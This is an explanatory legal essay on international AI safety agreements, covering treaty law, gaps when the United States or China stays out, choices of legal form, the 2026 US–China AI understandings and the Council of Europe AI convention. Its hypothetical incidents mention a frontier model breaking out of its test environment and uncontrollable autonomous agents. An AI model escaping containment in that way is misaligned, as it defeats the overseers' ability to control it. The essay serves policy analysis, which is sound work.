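# International AI safety agreements with missing parties: the legal gaps in cooperation

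## What makes an agreement between states binding, and where the gaps arise

In an international AI safety agreement, states undertake to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, for instance by reporting accidents to one another, testing models before release or limiting the size of the models anyone may train. No world legislature can impose these duties, so each state is bound only if it consents. An agreement can therefore exist and operate without a *key state*, meaning a state whose absence keeps the agreement from achieving its purpose because it hosts the leading developers or controls the supply of chips. Its absence leaves a *cooperation gap*, which is a joint activity that states want to carry out, or a duty they want to rely on, that has no legal basis in force between them.

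Governments have already produced many texts on AI, from the OECD's 2019 principles to the Council of Europe's 2024 framework convention. In *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), Scholefield, Martin and Barten report a common complaint among researchers that many of these efforts rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles. Proposals for firmer agreements mostly concern *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A developer makes such a model in a *training run*, a long computation that adjusts the model's internal numbers to fit a large body of data. Engineers measure this computation, or compute, in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days.

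A *compute threshold* is an amount of training compute above which rules apply. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ FLOP to mark general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues compare have starting thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Compute thresholds are practical because compute is a physical resource that outsiders can detect and count. But the link between compute and capability is an observed regularity, not a law of nature, and better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Some researchers would revise the threshold every couple of months, which would be difficult under a treaty.

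### From negotiation to termination

Suppose twelve states, including the United States and China, negotiate a treaty on AI incidents. Its main article obliges each state to tell the others within 72 hours about any serious incident involving a frontier model developed on its territory, such as a model breaking out of its test environment. Most of the rules on how such a text becomes law are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). Calling it "the law-of-treaties convention" avoids confusion with the Vienna convention on the ozone layer.

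Presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can commit a state by virtue of their office. A technology minister or the head of a national AI institute generally needs *full powers*, a document from the state's competent authority authorizing them to act for it. An act without authorization has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it. Negotiation ends with *adoption*, when the states settle the text. All of them must agree to it, except at an international conference, where the default is two thirds of those present and voting. Adoption does not oblige any state to report an incident, but it does bring into operation the clauses needed before the rest of the treaty applies, such as those on how states join and when the treaty takes effect.

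A treaty can provide that signature alone binds a state, but most modern treaties require a further step, such as ratification. Where they do, the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* explains, signature authenticates the text and expresses a willingness to continue the treaty-making process. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the *signatory* must then refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. This is a limited duty. If a treaty required its parties to report AI incidents, a signatory that kept quiet about one would not be in breach. A signatory that ordered its laboratories to destroy all their incident records would find its conduct harder to defend, though it could free itself of the duty for the future by announcing that it will not join.

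*Ratification* is the formal act by which a state consents to be bound. Domestic approval usually comes first, but the state establishes its consent internationally through an instrument of ratification, a document it typically gives to the treaty's custodian, the depositary. *International Law and Agreements*, a Congressional Research Service report (Mulligan, 2023), explains that in the United States two thirds of the Senate must consent before the president can ratify. American lawyers tend to use "treaty" only for agreements that have gone through the Senate, but in international law the word covers binding agreements between states more generally. If the treaty allows it, a state that never signed may join later by *accession*, which has the same legal effect as ratification. A state may also attach a *reservation*, a statement that excludes or modifies a provision for itself, unless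 the treaty forbids this or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. For example, one of the twelve states might try to ratify the incident treaty with a reservation excluding its military laboratories.

Even then, the duty to report may not exist yet, because the treaty must first *enter into force*. The negotiators choose the condition for this, for example thirty days after the fifth ratification. If they don't choose one, Article 24 requires every negotiating state to have consented. The incident treaty would then bind nobody if eleven states ratified it and one did not. States that want to start sooner can agree on *provisional application*, which means applying all or part of the treaty before it enters into force. By default, though, a state can end this for itself by notifying the others that it does not intend to become a party.

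Once the treaty is in force, each state that has consented to be bound by it is a *party*. Every other state is a *non-party*, including one that has signed but has not consented to be bound. Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires parties to perform the treaty in good faith. If the treaty requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours, a party that sends an empty one-line notice in the seventy-first hour has met the deadline but arguably still breached the treaty. Unless the text provides otherwise, the reporting duty does not cover incidents that were over before the treaty entered into force for that state.

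A party also cannot excuse itself by pointing to its domestic law. This matters for AI because the treaty binds states, while companies have the knowledge. Some treaty provisions are not "self-executing" in the United States. Mulligan explains that such provisions bind the country internationally, but American courts cannot enforce them until Congress legislates. If the reporting duty were not self-executing and Congress never required developers to tell the government about incidents, the United States could be in breach towards eleven other states even though no American company had broken an American law.

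The second rule, Article 34 of the law-of-treaties convention, is that a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without that state's consent. An obligation arises only if the third state accepts it expressly and in writing, whereas the law presumes assent to a right until the state indicates otherwise. The twelve could therefore offer their incident alerts to every other country, but could not require a thirteenth country to send any. How they may put pressure on that country is a separate question. A treaty rule can also bind outsiders if it becomes customary law, which Mulligan describes as the general and consistent practice of states acting from a sense of legal obligation. AI incident reporting is probably too new for much practice of that kind to exist.

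A treaty ends as its terms provide, or at any time if all the parties consent. It does not end merely because departures have left fewer parties than were needed for entry into force, unless the text provides for that. Termination releases the parties from further performance, but rights and obligations that arose while they were performing the treaty survive. If a treaty required parties to report AI incidents, for example, they would not have to report incidents that occurred after it ended, but a party that had hidden one while it was in force would still have to answer for it.

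### Where the United States and China stand

Even the convention on the law of treaties has a missing party, the United States. It signed the convention on 24 April 1970, and President Nixon urged the Senate to consent to it, according to the U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971). The treaty database behind the Dutch government's *Vienna Convention on the law of treaties* page lists 119 parties and still shows only a signature for the United States.

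By the logic of Article 34, the convention's rules bind the United States only where they are also customary law. According to Mulligan, American courts and the executive branch generally regard the convention as reflecting custom "on many matters", and one federal appeals court calls it an authoritative guide. But the American Law Institute's 1987 restatement of foreign relations law found that the convention does not accord in all respects with American understanding and practice, and a witness told a Senate committee in 2016 that, in the Senate's opinion, it departs from custom in important respects. The two basic rules are more secure than the details, since the convention's preamble already treats free consent and good faith as universally recognised principles. A drafter who wants a particular notice period or dispute procedure to bind the United States would do better to write it into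 the AI treaty than to rely on the convention or custom.

China did accede to the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, on 3 September 1997 according to the United Nations' status sheet, but with a reservation to Article 66. That article lets one side start conciliation when the two cannot resolve a dispute about ending or leaving a treaty, and lets it take a narrower set of questions to the International Court of Justice. If China left the incident treaty and the others thought its exit unlawful, they could not use Article 66 to force it into conciliation. The convention does not apply as a treaty between China and the United States, so both would have to argue from customary international law and the terms of the AI agreement.

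### Six ways a cooperation gap arises

The stages of the incident treaty's life show where a legal basis can be missing:

1. A key state never joins. The United States negotiates, dislikes the result and goes home, and the other eleven have no right to hear about incidents at American developers.
2. A key state signs but does not ratify. China signs at a ceremony and the instrument of ratification never arrives, so Beijing owes the others restraint under Article 18 and no reports.
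3. The text is only a *political commitment*, an undertaking that the states do not mean to be legally binding. The twelve declare that they "intend to share" incident reports, and one of them stops sharing without breaching any treaty.
4. The subject falls outside the scope. The treaty covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the model that escapes took a tenth of that.
5. The term runs out. The treaty lasts five years, the parties fail to renew it in time, and the next incident finds nobody under a duty to report.
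6. A party withdraws. It gives notice under the exit clause, the notice period passes, and its reports stop.

These gaps differ in how many states they affect. A state that refuses to join, fails to ratify or withdraws is not bound, but the other states remain bound to each other if the treaty is in force among them. If the treaty's term expires, its duties end for every party, and if the text omits a subject, no party has a duty on that subject under the treaty.

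The political commitment is the hardest to recognise in advance. Under the law-of-treaties convention, a document's title does not decide whether it is a treaty, so a "declaration" may be binding and an "agreement" may not. The American Society of International Law's *Treaties as Binding International Obligation* notes that even a spoken undertaking can bind under customary law, though its terms may be hard to prove. Lawyers look for signs of what the states intended, and mere statements of common purpose suggest that they did not intend to be bound. *Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements* warns that these signs are hard to read when governments want the world to take their general phrases seriously. Its examples are the Cairo, Yalta and Potsdam agreements of the Second World War, from which readers drew conflicting conclusions about what the parties had intended. States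 can therefore disagree about whether a commitment leaves a legal gap, and may discover this only when a dispute arises.

Governments can cooperate despite a gap in the law. They can share incident reports without a treaty, for example, and Mulligan points out that non-binding instruments may carry considerable moral and political weight. But if one government stops sending reports, the others have no legal claim against it.

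### Why gaps cost more in AI

Frontier AI development is concentrated in very few places, so an incident treaty with a hundred parties would still leave out much of what it was meant to cover if the United States and China did not join. *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, describes American companies pushing the frontier with the most advanced chips and a growing number of data centres, while China pursues wide adoption of cheaper, open models under US-led restrictions on its chip purchases. The report also quotes an essay by Dario Amodei, head of the American developer Anthropic, on the need to work with China, "the autocratic country with by far the most advanced AI capabilities". Amodei is not neutral, since the same essay argued for slowing China down, and Beijing responded by complaining of fearmongering.

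The damage one outsider does depends on the duty the agreement imposes. If a key state stays out of the incident treaty, the parties lose its reports but still benefit from their own. A cap on training runs is far more fragile, because one developer outside it can build the model the parties agreed not to build, and that model's effects can cross borders. The parties would then bear the risk without having the capability, so each would have a reason to leave. Scholefield and colleagues list three arguments for regulating AI internationally: verification needs cooperation because the hardware supply chain is global, harms cross borders, and competition between states can crowd out safety. All three apply equally to an agreement that lacks a key state.

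Open models complicate incident reporting when the developer's country is not a party to the treaty. ABC News notes that Chinese models have gained traction with American companies. If the United States were a party to the incident treaty and China were not, the US government could require those companies to report what went wrong on their own systems, but it would have no treaty right to an explanation from the Chinese developer.

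Some experts doubt that the United States and China can reach a formal agreement, or that they need one. Shortly before the meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi planned for September 2026, Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University said that a formal agreement "may be near impossible", and that it would be enough for the two leaders to create political space by acknowledging risks to both countries. She may well be right about what is attainable, but most of what the two governments did together on that basis would fall into a cooperation gap from the start and would last only as long as both wanted it to.

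## Choosing the legal form of an AI agreement

States can put a duty to report AI incidents into at least five kinds of document. The choice affects who has to approve the duty, how soon it applies and how easily the next government can drop it. It also affects whether the states' officials may exchange test results, give each other's experts access to a model, share classified information or inspect a data centre together.

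| Form | Who can conclude it | Usual time | Can the next government drop it? | Joint work it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full treaty | Leaders, foreign ministers or envoys with full powers, usually followed by domestic approval | One year to many | Yes, under the exit clause and after any notice period | All four activities, if domestic law allows them |
| Framework convention with protocols | The same people, with separate ratification for each protocol | A few years, then more for each protocol | Yes, usually for a single protocol too | Meetings and general information first; access and inspections under a protocol |
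| Executive agreement (US) | The president or an authorised official, without a Senate vote | Days to months once the text is ready | Yes, usually by the president alone, after any notice period | Incident alerts, test results, classified information; company inspections only with a statute |
| Political commitment | Leaders or ministers | One meeting can be enough | Yes, at once | Whatever officials may already share; voluntary access to models |
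| Memorandum between agencies | Heads of agencies, within their mandate | Weeks to months | Yes, at once if it is non-binding | Technical exchange; joint tests with the developer's consent |

### What each form can support

Full treaties are slow partly because states must ratify them after signing. New START, a nuclear arms treaty between only two states, was signed on 8 April 2010 and entered into force ten months later. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and took more than four years. A treaty can give foreign inspectors a right of entry and immunity from local courts, but even that may not get them into a private company. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing act, which provides for warrants when an owner refuses entry, until October 1998. Inspections of American data centres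 would probably need a similar statute.

A framework convention leaves the difficult duties to later protocols. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer mostly committed its parties to do research and share information, and two years later the Montreal Protocol added limits on particular chemicals. An AI convention could set up an annual conference now and leave incident reports and model testing to later protocols, when experts have a better idea of what to measure. But a state can join the convention without joining the protocols. The United States ratified the 1992 climate convention but never its Kyoto Protocol. A key state could likewise attend every AI conference without being obliged to report incidents.

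An *executive agreement* is a binding agreement that the US president concludes without submitting it to the Senate, though international law treats it like any other treaty. The closest models for an AI incident channel take this form. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, American and Soviet representatives signed a memorandum that set up the Washington–Moscow hotline. The memorandum included an annex on the circuits and teleprinters, and it took effect the same day. In a 1971 agreement that also took effect on signature, the two governments promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk starting a war.

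The president cannot use an executive agreement to override an act of Congress, which limits how the United States can share test results. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses a company's confidential data without legal authority commits a crime. An American agency that had tested a developer's unreleased model would therefore need the developer's consent or some legal authority to send the results to China, and a political commitment provides neither. The requirements for sharing classified information are stricter. The United States normally shares it under a security agreement that obliges the recipient to protect it, and such an agreement is easier to imagine with an ally than with China.

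A political commitment can cover anything that officials already have the power to do. The State Department regarded the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a set of political commitments, and President Trump was able to leave it in May 2018 without a notice period.

Agencies can also sign their own documents on technical work, as the United States and Britain did in April 2024 for joint testing by their AI safety institutes. A document titled "memorandum of understanding" may or may not be binding. British officials mostly reserve the title for non-binding texts, but the 1963 hotline agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union had the same title and bound both governments. An agency that wants to avoid legal obligations should therefore state in the text that it creates none, and write "intends to" where a treaty would use "shall".

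### American and Chinese procedure

US presidents conclude the great majority of binding international agreements as executive agreements, which do not need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. These rely on an act of Congress, an earlier treaty or the president's own constitutional powers. No statute settles which route an AI agreement must take. Under a State Department procedure known as Circular 175, officials consider factors such as whether the agreement needs new legislation, how long it will last and how the United States handled similar agreements before. An incident hotline could plausibly rest on the president's own powers over diplomacy, but a cap on training runs would need legislation to bind developers.

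Until 2023 no general law required a president to tell Congress about political commitments, because the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 covered only binding agreements. An amendment that took effect in September 2023 added "qualifying non-binding instruments". An instrument qualifies if one could reasonably expect it to have a significant impact on US foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of one of the two foreign affairs committees asks about it in writing. The State Department must now report binding agreements and qualifying instruments to Congress every month and publish the texts, with exceptions such as classified material. This reporting does not give Congress a vote. The amendment also exempts non-binding instruments that rest on the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. The reporting requirement might therefore not apply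 to a non-binding understanding about AI in weapons if the Pentagon concluded it.

China's 1990 law on concluding treaties distinguishes between agreements made in the name of the state, the government and a single ministry. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify important agreements, including those that differ from Chinese statutes and those that the negotiators have made subject to ratification. The State Council, China's cabinet, approves many of the others, and ministries can conclude agreements on matters within their authority. The Communist Party leadership controls these bodies, so how fast an agreement goes through depends largely on the leadership's decision.

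China and the United States can both join the same binding agreement through their own domestic procedures. On 3 September 2016 China's Standing Committee voted to ratify the Paris climate agreement, and both countries formally joined it that day. President Obama had accepted it as an executive agreement. Nine months later his successor announced that the United States would leave.

### The US–China understandings of 2026

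The current talks go back to Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. A foreign ministry spokesperson said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to state news agency Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes an earlier dialogue between the two countries, which the White House National Security Council and the State Department led on the American side. Washington treated it as a specialised channel for managing risk, while Beijing saw it more as one pillar of the wider relationship, rather like past climate talks.

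On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York for twelve hours. The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* reported Bessent as saying the United States had proposed a mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of national security incidents. The next day he announced that the two sides had "formalized" the dialogue. Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit* reported that he expected them to define shared protocols next for critical threats, including uncontrollable autonomous agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups.

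Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. The American list is the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). According to its passage on AI, quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits, would hold the next exchange by November, and "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese list appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Its seventh point closely matches the American text but calls the forum the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The White House also announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which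 Trump prefers, but the Chinese list does not include this agreement and uses "AI" throughout.

Neither list defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what notice each side would give. Six weeks later, Bessent said that the two sides had agreed to establish the channel and that he also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported those remarks and noted that Trump had been reluctant in September to add guardrails.

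When the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the accounts diverged. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Xinhua presents this as Xi's view and does not report that Trump agreed. The agreement it does report is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* interpreted the Chinese account as a pledge by both sides to cooperate more on AI. On the same day, the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presented the two presidents as opposed.

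The American claims came a day later and went much further. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him giving two different rules. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and then that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". A system that picks a single target for a drone would fall under the first rule but perhaps not the second. Trump told reporters the same day that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain, how they would apply or when the two sides would negotiate them.

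No text had filled these gaps by the end of November. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. Centrum.cz's Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asked whether approving a whole operation would count as human involvement or a commander would have to confirm each strike. It also pointed out that the Chinese foreign ministry had not mentioned limits on military systems, and that President Biden and Xi had made a narrower agreement in November 2024 that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons.

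### Do these statements bind anyone?

Under Article 2 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law, in one document or several related ones, whatever its title. The September lists are in writing and record agreement, so they meet part of the definition. But each government issued its own list, under a different name for the dialogue, instead of publishing a common text. Separate documents can form a treaty, as when two ambassadors exchange letters, but each of those letters is addressed to the other government, and one accepts what the other offers.

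An unsigned document can still be a legally binding agreement. In *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf* (1978), the International Court of Justice considered a communiqué that the Greek and Turkish prime ministers had issued directly to the press, without signing or initialling it. The Court held that a joint communiqué can be binding, depending on its terms and context, but found that the terms of this one did not commit the two leaders to bring their dispute to the Court.

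In *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994), by contrast, the Court held that the signed minutes of a meeting were a binding agreement. The foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia had signed them in Doha in December 1990. The minutes allowed the territorial dispute between Qatar and Bahrain to go to the Court if Saudi mediation had not settled it by the following May. Bahrain's minister later stated that he had never intended to make a legally binding agreement. The Court did not think his private intention mattered, because he had signed a text that listed commitments his government accepted and did not merely record what was said.

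The September promise of an incident channel comes closest to those minutes. Both governments published almost the same sentence about it, and it describes something they will do. If China refused to set up any channel, an American lawyer could argue that it had broken an agreement, but the argument would be weak. Nobody is known to have signed the sentence, it sets no deadline and doesn't define an incident, and neither side would have to send anything through the channel once it was working. The Chinese list also includes items that are clearly not legal commitments, such as a recollection of the wartime alliance and a welcome for two giant pandas. It also includes a plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, so the governments evidently can announce a formal document when they want one. The dialogue and the channel are best read as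 political commitments.

The Shenzhen understanding has even less to support it, since no common text is known. Even if the presidents reached a spoken agreement, its terms would be hard to prove, because the American account contains two versions of the rule and the Chinese account contains neither.

A state can also bind itself by a unilateral promise. In 1974, France's president and ministers publicly announced several times that the country would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere after that year's series. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases, brought by Australia and New Zealand, the International Court of Justice held that these statements bound France, although no other state had accepted them or given anything in return. They were binding because France intended to be bound, which the judges inferred from the words and circumstances. The judges added that such statements should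 be read narrowly when they limit a state's freedom of action.

The French statements identified the actor, the conduct and the time. In his remark about guardrails, Trump announced a plan without any content, and Xi said what both countries should do. Bessent described what two presidents had agreed but did not make a promise for the United States, and he could not make one for China. His office is also a problem, because he is neither president nor foreign minister. In a 2006 case between Congo and Rwanda, the Court accepted that other ministers may commit a state within their own field, but required clear and specific terms. Bessent heads the Treasury, and military operations are outside its field.

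In the *Frontier Dispute* case of 1986, the Court declined to treat a remark by Mali's president, made in a press interview about a border dispute with Burkina Faso, as a binding promise. It did so partly because the two states could have made an ordinary agreement instead. Trump and Xi could also have made an ordinary agreement when they spent an afternoon together in a guesthouse in Shenzhen.

Unless the two governments have signed a document they haven't published, either can ignore the channel without breaking a treaty. A secret agreement can be valid, although the UN Charter bars the parties to an unregistered treaty from invoking it before UN bodies.

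The United States and China could make the channel legally binding with a one- or two-page agreement modeled on the 1963 US-Soviet hotline agreement. The text would name a contact point on each side, define an incident, require each government to report one within a fixed number of hours, provide for regular test messages, and take effect on signature. The US president could probably conclude it without Senate approval. China could conclude it at government level, unless the parties made it subject to ratification.

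### Start with binding duties or with soft commitments?

The history of nuclear accident reporting supports both binding and voluntary approaches. In January 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on which accidents states should report to their neighbours. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government kept quiet, and other countries learned of the accident only after Swedish monitors detected the radiation two days later. States adopted a binding convention on early notification that September, and it entered into force in October. Supporters of binding duties can point to the Soviet silence and to a treaty in force six months after the accident. Those who would start with voluntary guidelines can reply that negotiators were able to move so fast because they had the 1985 text to work from, though it also took a disaster to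 make them negotiate.

The case for a binding agreement is strongest when one state has to give up something valuable in reliance on another's promise. In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the chemical weapons declared by parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and international inspectors verified the destruction of all the declared stockpiles. A press statement probably could not have supported disarmament on those terms. A legal duty also gives officials an argument against colleagues who would rather keep an incident secret, and an exit clause with a notice period gives the other parties time to prepare. But states can still leave a treaty, as the United States did with the Paris agreement, and a president who seeks Senate consent may not get it, as happened with the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999.

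Soft commitments can achieve a lot when each side would benefit from acting anyway. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its short-range land-based nuclear weapons from abroad and take tactical ones off its surface ships. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. The two countries withdrew thousands of weapons from deployment without a treaty. But the arrangement had no inspections, so outsiders could never fully confirm what Moscow had done.

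Starting with a non-binding agreement can also give states the experience they need for a later treaty. In 1989 two UN agencies set up a voluntary procedure under which importing countries could decide whether to accept certain hazardous chemicals and pesticides. After nearly a decade of practice, states made the procedure binding in the Rotterdam Convention of 1998. AI testing is still at the voluntary stage, since laboratories and governments are still changing the tests. A treaty that fixed one evaluation method in 2026 could be out of date before enough states had ratified it.

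A drafter can choose a different legal form for each commitment. The incident channel is ready for a short binding agreement, because the duty is simple and the two governments have already announced it. An exchange of testing methods can begin under a memorandum between agencies that sets a date for deciding whether to make any of it binding. Access to unreleased models and inspections of data centres would need a treaty and, in the United States, probably a statute as well. Both will have to wait, because Trump rejected global regulation on the day he met Xi.

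## Deciding who must join before the agreement takes effect

Negotiators often include a *minimum participation clause*, under which the treaty binds nobody until a given number or set of states has ratified it. If the clause requires only a few ratifications, an AI treaty may take effect without any state where companies build frontier models. Requiring ratification by the United States and China would prevent this, but it would also let either country keep the treaty from ever taking effect.

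### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a 46-state organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Eleven non-member states had joined the negotiations, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, but China had not.

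Albania became the 21st signatory of the Council of Europe's AI convention on 15 June 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The Dutch government's Treaty Database, on its page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists the signatories as 15 Council of Europe member states, five other states (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay) and the EU. Only the EU has ratified the convention, which it did on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). No other ratification had followed by late September, when the Hungarian business site Portfolio published *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). The United States signed on the first day the convention was open for signature, under President Biden, but has not ratified it.

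Article 30 of the convention (Council of Europe, 2024) requires five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, to consent to be bound before the convention can take effect. The EU counts towards the five as a signatory, but not towards the three, because it is not a member state of the Council of Europe. Four more ratifications are therefore necessary, at least three of them from member states. If the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel all ratified, the convention would have five ratifications but would still not be in force.

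None of the EU's 27 members has signed, probably because the EU has already legislated on the subject in its AI Act, and under EU law usually only the Union can make treaties that affect its common rules. In practice, the three required Council of Europe members must therefore come from the 19 outside the EU, 15 of which have signed. Iceland, Liechtenstein, San Marino and Andorra, together with the EU, could bring the convention into force without any state that hosts a leading AI developer.

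Three months must pass after the last necessary ratification, and the convention then enters into force on the first day of the following month. If that ratification came on any day in December 2026, the three months would end in March 2027 and the convention would take effect on 1 April. If it came on 28 November, the convention would take effect on 1 March. A state that ratifies later goes through the same wait before the convention binds it.

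States that took no part in the negotiations, such as China, may accede only after the convention has entered into force, by invitation, and only if every party agrees. Any state that had ratified by then, whether the United States or San Marino, could block an invitation to China.

Companies develop most frontier models, so the important choice for AI safety is in Article 3. It requires parties to apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf (Council of Europe, 2024). For other private activity, each party chooses between applying the convention's principles and obligations directly and taking "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), these measures can be administrative or even voluntary. Each party declares its choice when it signs or ratifies and may change it at any time.

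The EU declared that it would use the AI Act to apply the principles and obligations to companies that sell, supply or use AI systems in the Union. Norway also chose direct application, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". The United States has made no declaration and would have to make one when ratifying. If it also chose other measures, it could argue that its developers' voluntary commitments were enough, provided those commitments addressed the risks.

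The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the convention "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", as quoted in *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American advocacy group. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects exemptions for most private-sector activity to limit the convention's effectiveness. "Exemption" is a little strong, since every party must address risks from private actors in some way, but the minimum requirement is low.

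Several exclusions narrow the convention further. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still comply with international law. The convention does not cover national defence at all. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exclusion might or might not cover a model that broke out of a laboratory's test environment. Parties must exchange relevant information about AI risks, including risks that arise in research, but only "as appropriate", and the convention sets no deadline and does not define an incident.

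A Conference of the Parties, made up of government representatives, will follow up on how the convention is carried out, but it will not exist until the convention enters into force. It can recommend how to interpret the convention, help to settle disputes and propose amendments. Each party must report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference has no inspectors, cannot impose penalties and can make only non-binding recommendations. Any party can leave the convention on a little over three months' notice.

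Only the EU has ratified the convention in two years. Portfolio suggests that domestic approval is slow, and that governments may be wary of a Conference that would gradually develop common expectations about how to apply the convention. It also cites the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh's term "expressive hard law" for a text that is binding in form but so far works mainly as a signal. Signing has already given governments most of the reputational benefit. Negotiators can therefore set a low number of required ratifications and still wait a long time, because a low threshold doesn't give governments a reason to hurry.

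### A low number, a share of the problem, or named states

A low number lets a treaty start small and grow. The Council of Europe used the same formula of five ratifications, including three by member states, for its 2001 convention on cybercrime, which took effect in July 2004. The United States, which had helped to negotiate it, ratified in 2006, and the convention now has more than seventy parties. The Council sometimes sets a higher number. Its December 2025 convention on a claims commission for Ukraine needs at least 25 ratifications, according to Point.md's *Moldova a ratificat convenția privind înființarea unei comisii de revendicări pentru Ucraina*. This may be because a body that assesses war damage needs enough members to pay for it.

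A small group of countries can also start a treaty that the other camp never joins. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier, according to the Reuters report *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Reuters named Russia and Brazil among them, but not the United States. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), from the Russian business site Klerk.ru, puts the later total at 38 and says that the agreement takes effect on 26 November 2026. It gives the same date for the Russian government's decree approving the agreement, so it may have confused the two. China and the United States have each backed a binding AI text that the other has not signed.

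Negotiators can instead require ratification by countries that account for a set share of the problem. To take effect, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 needed 55 ratifications, including industrialised countries that had produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for 36.1% and Russia for 17.4%. After President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, Russia could block it alone, because the other industrialised countries accounted for only 46.5%. In May 2004 the EU settled its terms for Russia to join the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said the same day that this would help Kyoto's prospects. Russia ratified the protocol that November, and it took effect in February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

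The Paris Agreement also set thresholds of 55 parties and 55% of emissions, but it counted greenhouse gas emissions from the whole world. China accounted for about 20% of these in the official figures and the United States for about 18%, so neither could block the agreement alone. It entered into force in November 2016, less than a year after its adoption. Such a test applies only once, so the agreement stayed in force when the United States later left.

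Under a share clause, a state can stop the treaty from taking effect by staying out if all the other states together fall short of the threshold. Suppose that three states host 50%, 30% and 20% of the world's frontier training compute (invented figures). With a threshold of 55%, only the largest can block the treaty, because the other two reach 50%. At 75%, the second can block it too, since the treaty would have only 70% without it. At 85%, all three can, because even without the smallest the treaty would have only 80%.

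A drafter would also have to decide which country the compute counts towards. Emissions have a location, but an American company may train a model in a data centre in the Gulf, and each country's share could be quite different depending on whether the treaty uses the developer's home country or the data centre's location. The shares also change every year, and governments may keep some facilities secret. The treaty would therefore need an annex listing agreed shares for a fixed date, and negotiating that list could be as hard as negotiating the duties.

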